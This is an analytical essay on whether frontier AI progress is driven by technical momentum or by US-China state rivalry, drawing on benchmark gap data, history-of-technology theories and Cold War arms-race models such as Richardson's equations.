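# Is frontier AI progress driven by technical momentum or by rivalry between states?

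## The question and what would count as an answer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. Unlike a program that only plays chess, a single frontier model can write software, answer questions about law or medicine and work through mathematics. These systems have improved quickly for several years, and people disagree about why. One explanation, technical momentum, is that each advance follows from existing knowledge, tools and engineering communities, whatever rival governments do. Another, state rivalry, is that progress is as fast as it is because governments, above all those of the United States and China, fear falling behind one another. The two explanations imply different outcomes if either or both countries tried to slow down.

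### Who builds frontier AI, and from what

A handful of American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead the field. In September, ABC News (2026) listed the startups Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai and the technology giant Alibaba as the makers of China's most important models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months.

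By late 2026 the distance looked shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the developer published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then download and run). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were published on 4 November. On 3 December it was the best open-weight model, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so China leads among open models.

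These figures depend on the method, and "some months behind" is about as precise as anyone can be. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, and counting from that date makes the gap at release 52 days instead of 64. An undated comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model for questions they have seen. Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which matters a lot when the definition of the frontier includes private models.

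Developers make these systems from compute (the computing power used to train, run and test them), algorithms, data and skilled people. Miles Brundage outlines the process in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research institute RAND. A company first trains a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers rather than hand-written rules, on a large part of the text on the internet, from which it learns language and general knowledge. The company then trains the model on harder and harder problems by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score for success. Brundage's larger point, which he takes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that adding computing power and data has repeatedly worked better than the ingenious ideas researchers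 tried to build in by hand.

Algorithms still matter, because they determine how much capability a given amount of compute produces. A method that gets the same result with half the compute is as useful as having twice the chips. Skilled people find such methods and take them along when they change jobs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than Minimax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. Companies with so much less compute still stay within months of the leaders, which suggests that the other ingredients of progress spread between companies. Researchers use the term spillover for progress that followers make because a leader has shown that something works, or has released models, papers or products. One channel is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The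 US government accuses Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale.

### The counterfactual test

"What drives progress?" is too vague to answer. A more precise question is how much later the same capabilities would arrive if states were not rivals and everything else were the same. This interval is the counterfactual delay. A delay of three months would make rivalry a minor influence despite the attention it gets, while a delay of ten years would make it the main driver.

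Much depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine the rivalry gone. Here, removing it means removing governments' fear of one another and whatever they do because of it, while China, its engineers and its companies remain. Competition between companies in different countries remains too. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a price like that would put pressure on Anthropic even if no official in Washington or Beijing cared who was ahead.

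Some of what rival states do slows AI down. The United States has led efforts to keep the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026). Without rivalry, these measures probably would not exist and Chinese developers would have had better chips sooner, so removing rivalry could have sped up their progress. For the frontier as a whole, the answer is how much rivalry speeds up progress minus how much these measures slow it down.

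Causes can also substitute for one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fear of China and competition among American companies would each be enough to keep the laboratories near full speed. Removing either one alone delays some capability by two months, but removing both delays it by five years. Anyone who removed only the fear would conclude that rivalry between states hardly matters. That would correctly forecast what happens if the rivalry ends and nothing else changes, but it would be a badly incomplete explanation of why progress is fast. So a small delay from removing one cause does not show that the cause is unimportant, and the delays from removing causes separately need not add up to the delay from removing them all.

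The comparison also needs a date, because rivalry could have contributed almost nothing to the models of 2020 and could still contribute a great deal to those of 2028. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that could match people in most intellectual work. Historians will care about both periods, but an agreement signed now could only change the later models.

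Nobody can rerun history, so the evidence is indirect. Useful evidence includes the reasons decision-makers gave at the time, preferably in private, and whether separate teams reached the same result at about the same moment. Cases in which pressure from rival states rose or fell are more useful still, because they can show whether the pace of work changed with it. The gap between leaders and followers is a poor measure of how much later a result would have come without the leader. The 64 days in Raschka's comparison run from the first American model to reach a score to the day Moonshot published the weights of a model that matched it. Throughout that time, Moonshot could buy access to the American model and study it. Without an American company going first, Moonshot would probably have taken longer, so the gap is closer to a minimum for the delay than an estimate of it. Cold War weapons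 are better test cases in one respect, because governments have since opened many of the files, while most of the corresponding files on AI are inside companies.

### Four things a cause can affect

Delay measures only the pace of a capability trajectory, the path of AI abilities over time. A cause can also change the order in which abilities arrive, the kind of systems developers build, and whether anyone builds a given system at all.

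Technical momentum most naturally explains the order in which advances came. In Brundage's account, models first learn language and general knowledge from text, and reinforcement learning on difficult problems then builds on what they know. It is hard to see how any government could have reversed these stages.

Rivalry's influence is clearest when it explains why a technology exists at all. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats it as a precedent for handing that decision to AI. Better electronics made the system possible, but a state without an enemy would have had no reason to build it.

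The American restriction on chips, a product of state rivalry, has strongly affected the kind of AI systems China builds but, as far as anyone can tell, has had little effect on the pace of the frontier. Al Majalla describes how Chinese developers, short of the best chips, concentrated on research efficiency and on building up computing capacity at home. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 competed with leading American models after a training run that cost a fraction as much. Most Chinese laboratories also publish their weights and charge far less than their foreign competitors. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the same congressional commission, argues that this open ecosystem lets them innovate close to the frontier despite the chip shortage. Without the restrictions, Chinese companies might well have bought more chips and trained larger, costlier models like the American ones.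 But by Epoch AI's reckoning no Chinese model set the frontier in those years, so the date of each new record would have been roughly the same.

This example has two weaknesses. First, openness also has commercial causes. According to Luong, wide adoption brings improvements, which bring more adoption, and that would appeal even to a company with all the chips it wanted. Second, cheap Chinese models may have pushed American companies to move faster, in which case the restrictions indirectly affected the pace of the frontier.

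### Candidate drivers

Competition between companies is a third driver, alongside technical momentum and state rivalry. Sarah Kreps, a contributor to the RAND collection, observes that commercial developers now lead much of the most advanced work, and that their timelines and incentives can differ from those of governments. The money is also mostly private. Private investment in American AI came to nearly $300 billion in 2025, while Al Majalla puts federal AI contracts at more than $7 billion in 2026.

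Brundage thinks this competition already affects how companies behave. He wrote in 2025 that companies had sometimes held a finished model back for many months about two years earlier, but were now giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. He allows that more mature safety processes explain some of the change. He also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy under which it might relax its safeguards if others did so first. All of this could happen among companies in one city, without a foreign rival.

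The beliefs of individuals are a fourth driver. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds roughly that AI systems will at some point do most of the work of AI research, and that whoever gets there first will then improve faster than everyone else. The leader can turn that growing lead into weapons and defences that no opponent can match. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to hurry even if their rival is inactive, because falling a few months behind could be permanent. Others expect people to lose control of AI, which is a reason to stop, and others expect large economic changes but no decisive winner. The sensible decision therefore depends on which view someone holds, even when the technology and the rival are the same. When a small number of people run the leading companies, which of these views they hold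 could make a real difference.

The four drivers overlap. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the contest with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the arms-race story wins American AI firms their government's support. It also objects to the "inevitability" attributed to AI's present path. This is a criticism of the story of technical momentum, and it belongs to an older argument over whether technology follows a logic of its own.

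Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are racing yet. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its rules on chip exports. They suspect that some promoters of the race believe in it while others inflate the threat. If they are right, part of what looks like state rivalry indirectly reflects company interests. A real race could still develop, because China could come to feel that it has to race if enough Americans insist that it already is. Removing the rivalry and removing the talk of rivalry are therefore separate thought experiments, and they could delay AI progress by different amounts.

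### Why the answer matters

If rivalry drives progress, an agreement between states could slow it, because each government would lose its main reason to hurry. If momentum drives it, an agreement may have little effect, because the engineers, chips and known methods would remain and somebody would put them together. Rendall and colleagues, who favour restraint, concede that in the long run better algorithms will probably allow people to build extremely capable AI on widely accessible hardware, whatever the restrictions.

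Competition between companies is a different case, because a government can restrain its own companies by law without the agreement of other countries. But it may not want to. Opponents of AI regulation in the United States, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. Rivalry between states could therefore matter a great deal without adding to anyone's research budget, by keeping governments from imposing limits they otherwise would. A test that looked only for government funding and orders would miss this effect.

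Researchers also disagree about whether delay is desirable. Rendall and colleagues want time to work out how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, and they expect a race to cut that time short. Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty on the way to very capable AI is dangerous because states misjudge one another, and that faster, more open development could be safer.

Proposals to slow frontier AI development take two forms. In a unilateral slowdown, one company or country holds back while the others carry on, as American companies have done for short periods in 2026. In a coordinated slowdown, several companies or countries hold back together, and each can check that the others are keeping to the terms. The fullest version would include everyone near the frontier.

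## Technological determinism, momentum and social shaping

Historians and sociologists were debating whether technology follows its own course long before language models existed. Technological determinism is the view that it does, but the term covers two claims that people often conflate. The first is that technology shapes society, as the car reshaped cities. The second is that technology develops by its own logic, so people have little say over what comes next. Someone could accept that the car reshaped cities and still think that companies and governments chose to fill the cities with cars. Explaining frontier AI progress by technical momentum requires only a version of the second claim.

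### A fixed sequence of technologies

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued that technologies arrive in a fixed order. He thought the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill, and that no society could reach hydroelectric power before it had mastered steam, or nuclear power before it had gone through the age of electricity.

Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence, which he considered suggestive but well short of proof. Inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. Technology seems to make no leaps, since nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to draw power from the atom in 1700. Finally, he believed that many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

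This evidence is weak. Being willing to predict doesn't mean predicting correctly, and Heilbroner himself cites a list of embarrassing mistakes. To show that inventions come in clusters, he quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. But a surge in demand would produce the same clusters as a fixed path. The 21 means of flying could equally mean that there were many routes, and that inventors tried them in the same period because many people suddenly wanted to fly.

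The causes he proposes are more convincing. People need the knowledge behind a technology, and then the skill to make it. James Watt and Matthew Boulton understood how their steam engine should work and still struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Other industries must also be able to supply the parts, which requires specialised firms and a large stock of capital, and societies accumulate capital slowly. So even if technologies appear in a fixed order, money affects the pace, and a government could speed up progress by spending more.

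Heilbroner applied his claim only to the general level of productive technology in societies that want it, and he thought social influences decided where people used that technology. Manufacturers in France and then England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method failed to catch on in either country for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild traditions.

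Heilbroner also thought that technological determinism was a problem of one historical period, "high capitalism and low socialism", when technical change is fast and the institutions that might guide it are still rudimentary. If he is right, technical momentum is strong only while public control is weak, and a strong enough government could reduce it.

In a chapter of *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994), the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three ideas that people called "determinism". In the normative sense, a society lets efficiency and productivity settle questions that it once settled by political or moral argument. This depends on people's values, which could change. In the nomological sense, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow only one future, whatever people want. In the third sense, unintended consequences, inventions have effects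 that nobody foresaw. Such effects show that people control technology badly, but not that the outcome was fixed in advance.

Bimber thought only the nomological sense counted as technological determinism, and he found it implausible as a theory of history. According to The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a blog review of the collection, he also wanted scholars to stop using the language of determinism when discussing technology's social effects. His distinction helps clarify claims about AI. Someone who says that AI progress cannot be stopped may sound as if they mean the nomological kind, but often their reason is that investors and competitors will always choose the faster option, which is the normative kind. Rivalry between states could be one of the things that makes people choose speed.

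### How large systems gain momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes looked for a position between determinism and the view that society shapes everything. He studied technological systems, by which he meant machines together with the companies, banks, laws and engineering schools that keep them running. According to Sovacool, Lovell and Ting's *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, he proposed that these systems go through overlapping phases of invention, expansion, growth, momentum and style, where style is the character a system takes on in a particular place.

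A young technological system is open to influence because few people have committed themselves to it, and a lawmaker or a large customer can still change the design. Then companies buy specialised equipment, universities train engineers in the system's methods, and managers make careers in it. Each commitment gives somebody a reason to continue in the same direction and makes it harder to change course. By the time the system is mature, it influences society more than society influences it. Hughes called this property technological momentum. In Simon Fraser University's *Momentum*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg adds that an organisation's early technical choices form its culture, which then discourages people from exploring alternatives. His example is the electricity industry, which kept building around huge central generators even as solar power and other small-scale generation were proving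 efficient.

A technical system can lose its momentum. Sovacool and colleagues add later phases in which people reorganise or fight over a mature system, and it may decline.

Hughes also explained how the growth of a technological system creates new problems for inventors. In the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron and installed electric motors and lights. The iron and the motors disturbed the magnetic compass, and the errors mattered more as naval guns gained range. Hughes called a lagging component like this a reverse salient, a military term for a section of a front that has fallen behind the rest. By the eve of the First World War, Elmer Sperry and other inventors had built the gyrocompass, which magnetic fields do not affect. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, notes that an arms race was paying for their research. Rivalry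 between states therefore provided much of the money to solve a problem that the technology had created. Without the rivalry, somebody would probably still have invented the gyrocompass, since merchant ships had iron hulls too, but perhaps some years later.

Technical momentum, the hypothesis about AI, concerns where new abilities come from, whereas Hughes's technological momentum concerns why an established system keeps its direction. Hughes's momentum includes money, careers and political influence, all of which a government could have created. A state might build up an industry out of fear of an enemy, and the industry might continue for decades after the fear had gone. Hughes would call that momentum, but it would be bad evidence that rivalry does not matter.

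Technological momentum in Hughes's sense can even work against progress. A writer at The Society Pages complains that the word "momentum" suggests movement, when commitments to an existing technology usually cause paralysis. An AI industry with strong momentum might keep spending on larger versions of the same systems and ignore a better idea.

### How groups settle a design

Social shaping is the view that institutions, interests and choices decide which technologies people build and in what form. It starts from the fact that a new technology usually has several workable designs. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker showed this with the bicycle. According to Hughes's summary, sports cyclists, touring cyclists, older men and women all wanted different things from a bicycle in the late nineteenth century, and producers offered each group different machines, though nobody knew which would survive.

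Pinch and Bijker begin with the groups that care about an object and what it means to each of them. Young athletic men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because riding it took skill and nerve, while many others thought it was simply dangerous. Designs stop varying when the groups no longer see a problem, which Pinch and Bijker call closure. Sometimes advertising achieves this by persuading people that a machine is safe. Sometimes a design that solved one group's problem turns out to solve another's. Makers introduced the air-filled tyre to reduce vibration, and sports cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at it until they saw how fast it was. After that, almost everyone wanted air tyres, though for different reasons.

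The tyre also shows a limit of the theory, which is that groups choose what counts as success but not which designs achieve it. The sports cyclists changed their minds because air tyres were faster, and social influence could not have made a slow tyre win races.

Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman gave the view its name in their collection *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985). They argue that anyone who says a technology has affected society should also ask what shaped the technology. One of their examples, taken from Hughes, is Thomas Edison's light bulb. Edison wanted electric light to compete with gas on price, and copper wiring was a large part of his costs. A filament with high electrical resistance can give the same light with a smaller current, which needs less copper. So the prices of gas and copper influenced the choice of filament.

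In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) explains steady technological trends as partly self-fulfilling prophecies. Engineers and investors expect a trend to continue, so they put their effort into continuing it and neglect the alternatives. Such trends can therefore continue whoever is in charge, which makes them look like the best evidence for determinism. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, May 2026) cites the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen on a related point, that believing in determinism has real consequences. If voters and officials think AI will develop in one way whatever they do, they have little reason to try to influence it. But trends also depend on what is physically possible. Chipmakers planned for smaller transistors every few years, and the plan worked because the physics allowed it.

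### Selection by competition

Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, tried to reconcile the two sides in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He observed that scholars mostly used "determinism" to criticize positions they wanted to dismiss. He proposed using it for any claim that puts more weight on technology's independence and its power to shape society, which makes determinism a matter of degree.

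In a February 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described several kinds of claim that belong to this family. "Technological politics" means that people build their political aims into things, as when the planners of Paris laid out straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach riots. Dafoe thinks people often exaggerate Hughes's idea of technological momentum. Electric cars might have won if someone had invested more in them early on, but he suspects that the paths societies took were usually the more practical ones. A third kind of claim, which he takes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, is that unintended consequences shape societies more than any plan does. Dafoe is most interested in claims about long trends, such as faster transport and denser computer chips, which seem to continue whatever particular people decide.

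Dafoe next argues that the answer depends on the scale at which scholars look. Those who follow engineers from meeting to meeting find arguments, accidents and choices, and conclude that people shape technology, while those who compare centuries find trends and conclude that larger forces are involved. He compares them to scientists studying water, some of whom show that wind makes waves and others that thrown rocks do. These scientists would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead but cannot explain how the Moon causes this, though they would be right to ask for an explanation.

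Dafoe's answer is a mechanism he calls military-economic adaptationism. If one society adopts a new technology and becomes richer or stronger, its neighbours come under pressure to adopt it too, or risk losing resources, and eventually territory or independence, to that society. After enough time, most of the societies that remain are adopters. Dafoe responds to an old argument against determinism, that technology merely opens a door, by saying that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

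This does not require constant war. People see what happens to those who fall behind, so they act early, much as an aircraft designer can find a bad wing in a wind tunnel without crashing a plane. Most of the pressure therefore works through fear and imitation, which is one reason historians who study particular decisions may miss it.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. For more than 200 years the Tokugawa rulers limited contact with foreigners and restricted the production of firearms. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his guns, and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe exaggerates when he says the Japanese forgot how to make firearms, because the feudal domains kept guns throughout the period. But Japan did fall far behind, and foreign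 power ended the restrictions. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that Japan could hold out for so long because it was an island.

If Dafoe is right, rivalry itself produces some of what looks like momentum. Suppose the abilities of AI systems rise smoothly for several decades, undisturbed by any election, bankruptcy or resignation. This could happen because AI advances by its own logic, or because every developer that slows down loses its place to one that keeps going. We therefore cannot infer from steady progress whether technical momentum or rivalry is responsible. We could distinguish them only by looking at cases in which the competition eased.

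The theory is much better at explaining why inventions spread than why they appear. Competition forced Japan to acquire steamships that already existed. Rivalry can still explain some inventions, because a state that expects a rival to gain from one may pay to develop it first. The theory is also vague about timing. Competitive pressure took two centuries to reach Japan, so the theory may be correct and still tell us very little about whether rivalry brings an AI system forward by three months or three years.

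Wiblin objects that a country like Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, does not design its cities or housing policy for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined, but points out that claims about losing ground to an adversary still strongly influence domestic politics, including the American debate over AI regulation. Such claims matter even if the danger is small, if enough people believe in it.

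### A test on electric power

Hughes's history of electricity is useful for comparing these positions because the technology was mainly civilian and several countries developed it at the same time. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single system with several large, efficient stations and cheap power. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations, which supplied power at 10 different frequencies. Electricity cost more in London, and people used less of it.

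Hughes attributed the difference to the law. He did not find the worse science or machines that a purely technical explanation would predict. British physics was excellent, the universities taught electrical engineering much as American and German ones did, and London's small stations were well designed, with some equipment from the United States and Germany. But from 1882 onwards, Parliament passed acts that kept electricity supply within local government boundaries, because a parish or county could not regulate a system that extended beyond its territory. The engineers understood the harm, and their professional institution protested against boundaries that were "mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin".

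Social shaping best explains the difference between the cities, although not quite through the mechanism Pinch and Bijker describe. London's electricity system was fragmented because Parliament was protecting local authority, not because people there had come to agree that 10 frequencies solved their problems. Understanding Society's *technological inevitability* (2008) describes a similar pattern in railways, which the United States, Britain and France developed in different ways.

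The comparison is consistent with Heilbroner's claim that technologies develop in a fixed order. Generators and transformers came before large networks everywhere, and no law could have reversed that. Heilbroner also expected that new technology would have to fit existing institutions, but his theory does little to explain why London and Chicago looked so different.

Hughes's momentum helps to explain why the difference lasted, since the owners of 70 stations had obvious reasons to defend them. Dafoe gives the best account of how it ended. He says Britain kept a local system that suited its politics until the costs became excessive and a war made them impossible to ignore, and then moved to a national grid. He names the Second World War in the interview but the First World War in his 2015 paper. The paper must be right, because in 1926 Parliament created the board that built the grid.

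The war's role is hard to measure, because cheaper electricity abroad was already a problem for British industry and commercial pressure might have produced a grid eventually. Any effect the war had was to speed up Britain's adoption of something Chicago already had. Britain's laws delayed large networks there by perhaps two decades but probably did little to delay them in the United States. The same laws might have mattered much more if Parliament had governed Chicago, as the United States governs the leading AI companies today.

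### What the positions predict for AI

Heilbroner's view implies that the main abilities of AI systems should arrive in roughly the same order wherever people develop them, and that laws should mostly affect what people use them for. So far the order has been similar in the United States and China, but this is weak evidence because knowledge spreads between them. A proper test would need two communities with no contact.

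The order in which technologies are invented is also not always fixed. Dafoe points out that somebody could have invented the seatbelt before the car, since it does not depend on the engine. Some AI safety work may likewise not require more capable systems, in which case people could choose to do it first. He adds that making such a choice is hard, because someone has to find two lines of research that would both succeed, predict where each would lead, and persuade funders to back the better one.

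Technological momentum in Hughes's sense predicts that AI is becoming harder to influence, because companies are buying specialised chips and data centres and a growing number of engineers know one way of building these systems. If governments had wanted a different kind of AI, it would have been easier to insist on it in 2015 than in 2026. Momentum also predicts that the industry would keep growing for some time if rivalry between states ended. If companies cut their spending sharply as soon as governments lost interest, Hughes's concept would fit AI badly.

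Social shaping predicts that different settings will produce different kinds of AI, such as the cheap, open models that Chinese companies developed under chip restrictions. The theory is less informative about the speed of progress, although MacKenzie's argument about expectations does bear on it. If investors stopped believing that more compute would keep producing better models, they would stop paying for it, and progress would slow even if the belief had been true.

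Dafoe's own view of AI combines technical momentum with competition. He thinks each breakthrough has a window of time in which it is likely to happen. Researchers had the basic method for training neural networks long before it became useful, because computing was too expensive. Once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, and someone will find out what works. This part of the argument does not depend on rivalry. Rivalry matters later, when some developers consider holding back. They can do so for a while, as Japan did, but how long depends on how far behind their competitors are.

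A country could avoid this pressure if all its serious competitors held back too. But in AI, the military part of "military-economic" competition may weaken while the economic part continues. If the United States and China settled their differences, Dafoe's mechanism would still work through the companies, and his theory gives no way to calculate how much AI progress would slow.

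## Three explanations of arms races

Students of military strategy faced a similar puzzle during the Cold War, when the American and Soviet arsenals kept changing and several different causes could have been responsible. The political scientist Barry Buzan sorted the explanations into three models in his textbook *An Introduction to Strategic Studies* (1987). He used "arms dynamic" for all the pressures that lead states to acquire and replace weapons, and "arms race" only for unusually intense competition. An air force that buys new aircraft every twenty years may only be maintaining its position, because weapons go out of date.

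### Buzan's models

In the action-reaction model, a state arms because another state's weapons threaten it, and the other state then does the same. The response need not be the same kind of weapon. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith 2020) gives the example of castle builders competing with the makers of siege equipment. Sometimes a state has an explicit rule for how much to arm. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined.

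The domestic structure model puts the cause of arms races inside each country. Laboratories look for their next project, manufacturers need orders to keep their factories open, armed services compete with one another for money, and politicians like the jobs. Once a country has permanent institutions for designing weapons, they tend to produce new weapons even when the enemy does nothing. Much of the work on such explanations began as criticism of the action-reaction model. Smith quotes Dieter Senghaas, who wrote in 1990 that research on the histories of particular weapons had shown action-reaction to be "at least highly dubious, if not completely false".

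Buzan's third model, the technological imperative, is the closest to technical momentum. Technology advances across the whole economy, and much of what civilian industry learns has military uses. A country that builds airliners, chemical plants or computers acquires some of the skills it would need for bombers, poison gas or missile guidance, whether or not it wants them. Governments can spend more or less on research, but no single government decides whether the knowledge appears. Buzan describes states as "riders, and not the horse itself", which still leaves governments some influence over speed. In this model, even a state with no particular enemy has a reason to keep buying new weapons, because general improvements in technology make its old ones obsolete.

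Buzan thought the three models reinforce one another. Fear of a rival and the speed at which weapons become obsolete lead a government to set up permanent laboratories. The laboratories speed up the advance of technology and acquire their own interest in continuing it. Their results alarm the rival, which expands its own laboratories. Weapons also take many years to develop, so a government that waits for the enemy to move will be late. Governments therefore respond to weapons the enemy might have in ten years, and to an outsider this looks just like laboratories pursuing their own ideas.

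This makes it difficult to tell how much each cause contributed. Institutions that a rivalry created can outlast it, as with Hughes's momentum. Ending the rivalry might therefore have little effect at first and a larger one decades later, as those institutions shrink.

### Richardson's equations

The best-known mathematical version of action-reaction comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. If x is the amount of arms that country A has and y is the amount that country B has, then

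dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of the first equation is the rate at which A's arms are growing. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms, and a larger k means a stronger reaction. Richardson called the term ax fatigue. It represents how A's existing arms slow further growth, because they cost money and people tire of paying. The constant g doesn't depend on either country's arms. The second equation has the same form for B, with its own coefficients l, b and h.

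Richardson called g "grievance", meaning a hostility that would lead A to arm even if B had no weapons. Here it is more useful to treat g as all the arming that does not depend on the rival, which covers both domestic structure and the technological imperative. The term ky then stands for action-reaction.

Suppose a = 0.3, k = 0.2 and g = 10 for both countries, with time measured in years. These values are illustrative. A's arms stop changing when 0.2y − 0.3x + 10 = 0. Because the countries are identical, x = y, so 0.1x = 10 and both sides settle at 100.

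Now suppose that B disarms and stays disarmed. A's arms stop changing when 0.3x = 10, so they fall gradually to about 33. A still has about 70 after two years and 48 after five. If B only halves its arms, to 50, A's settle at about 67.

If k is zero, y drops out of A's equation. A settles at 33 whether B has 100 or nothing, so restraint by B has no effect on A.

In the original example the countries settle because fatigue outweighs reaction. If k were 0.4, reaction would outweigh fatigue and both arsenals would grow without limit, which is the spiral people usually mean by an arms race. Smith notes that three countries can also be unstable together even though each pair is stable. With the original numbers, any two countries settle at 100, but if three countries each react to both of the others, the total reaction of 0.4 exceeds the fatigue of 0.3 and all three arm without limit.

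Richardson compared his model with the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as it does in the unstable version of the model, and he took this as support. However, exponential growth could equally come from domestic pressure in each country, or from both sides responding to a third party. Smith calls this an identification problem, meaning that different causes can produce the same data.

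Two imaginary pairs of countries show how bad the problem can be. The first pair has the original numbers. In the second pair, neither country reacts to the other, but fatigue is weaker. All four countries start with no arms.

| | Countries that react | Countries that ignore each other |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue (a) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reaction (k) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Independent arming (g) | 10 | 10 |
| Arms of each after 10 years | 63 | 63 |
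| Level at which both settle | 100 | 100 |
| Level of one if the other disarms | 33 | 100 |

The two pairs of countries have the same arms at every moment, so you can't tell from the figures which pair is racing. They differ only when one country stops arming. Similarly, you can't tell from steady progress in AI whether rivalry between states is driving it.

Real countries are not identical, and statisticians can use events that affect only one of them to study how rivals respond to each other. Even so, Smith reports that most surveys have found limited evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type. The best case was India and Pakistan, whose military spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted an action-reaction process fairly well, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The estimates also depend on choices such as which exchange rate to use,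 and a researcher who tries enough versions can usually find one that agrees with what they already believed.

The interpretation needs two changes for AI. First, capability does not wear out or become too expensive to keep the way a fleet does, so x makes more sense as the pace of a country's progress than as the level it has reached. Second, k could be positive without anyone being afraid. A Chinese developer that studies American models learns more when those models are better. Because of this spillover, an American slowdown could slow China even if the Chinese government took no interest in the rivalry. A statistical estimate of k would therefore combine the effects of learning and fear.

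### Wohlstetter's evidence against a spiral

In the 1960s and early 1970s, many American critics of nuclear policy held a version of the action-reaction explanation in which American planners always overestimated future Soviet forces, built too much in response, and so drove the Soviet Union to build more. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Albert Wohlstetter tested the claim about overestimation. He compared 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, made by US defence secretaries between 1962 and 1971, with actual Soviet deployments.

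The middle of the predicted range was too high in only two of the 51 cases, and the top in only nine. On average, Soviet intercontinental missiles increased by about three times as much as the middle of the range implied. Wohlstetter accepted that Americans had overestimated these missiles in the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, but pointed out that in the same years they had underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe by roughly as much.

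A writer in The New York Review of Books disputed Wohlstetter's conclusion, arguing that the government's experts had usually overestimated the danger over twenty years and that the Soviet threat had seldom exceeded their worst case. This is wrong for the missiles and bombers in Wohlstetter's sample, since the Soviet total exceeded the top of the estimated range in 42 cases, but it could be right about other weapons or years.

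In a second article, *Rivals, But No "Race"*, Wohlstetter found that annual American spending on strategic forces (long-range nuclear weapons and the defences against them), adjusted for inflation, had fallen from more than $19 billion in its peak years around 1960 to $6.77 billion in 1974. The total explosive energy of the American stockpile had peaked at two and a half times its 1972 level. Soviet strategic spending rose fairly steadily over the same period. Wohlstetter thought it made little sense to speak of a race between countries "moving in quite different directions".

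Wohlstetter's explanation was that a state has other uses for its money, so if the enemy's forces are growing quickly, the best response may be to give up. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, cited the growth of Soviet missile forces as a reason not to build a thick defence of American cities, because the Soviet Union could overwhelm it. Conversely, the United States spent heavily on defences against bombers in the 1950s partly because planners had underestimated how soon Soviet missiles would make those defences much less useful. Wohlstetter added that if "reaction" covers every response, including spending less, then the action-reaction theory cannot be wrong and explains nothing.

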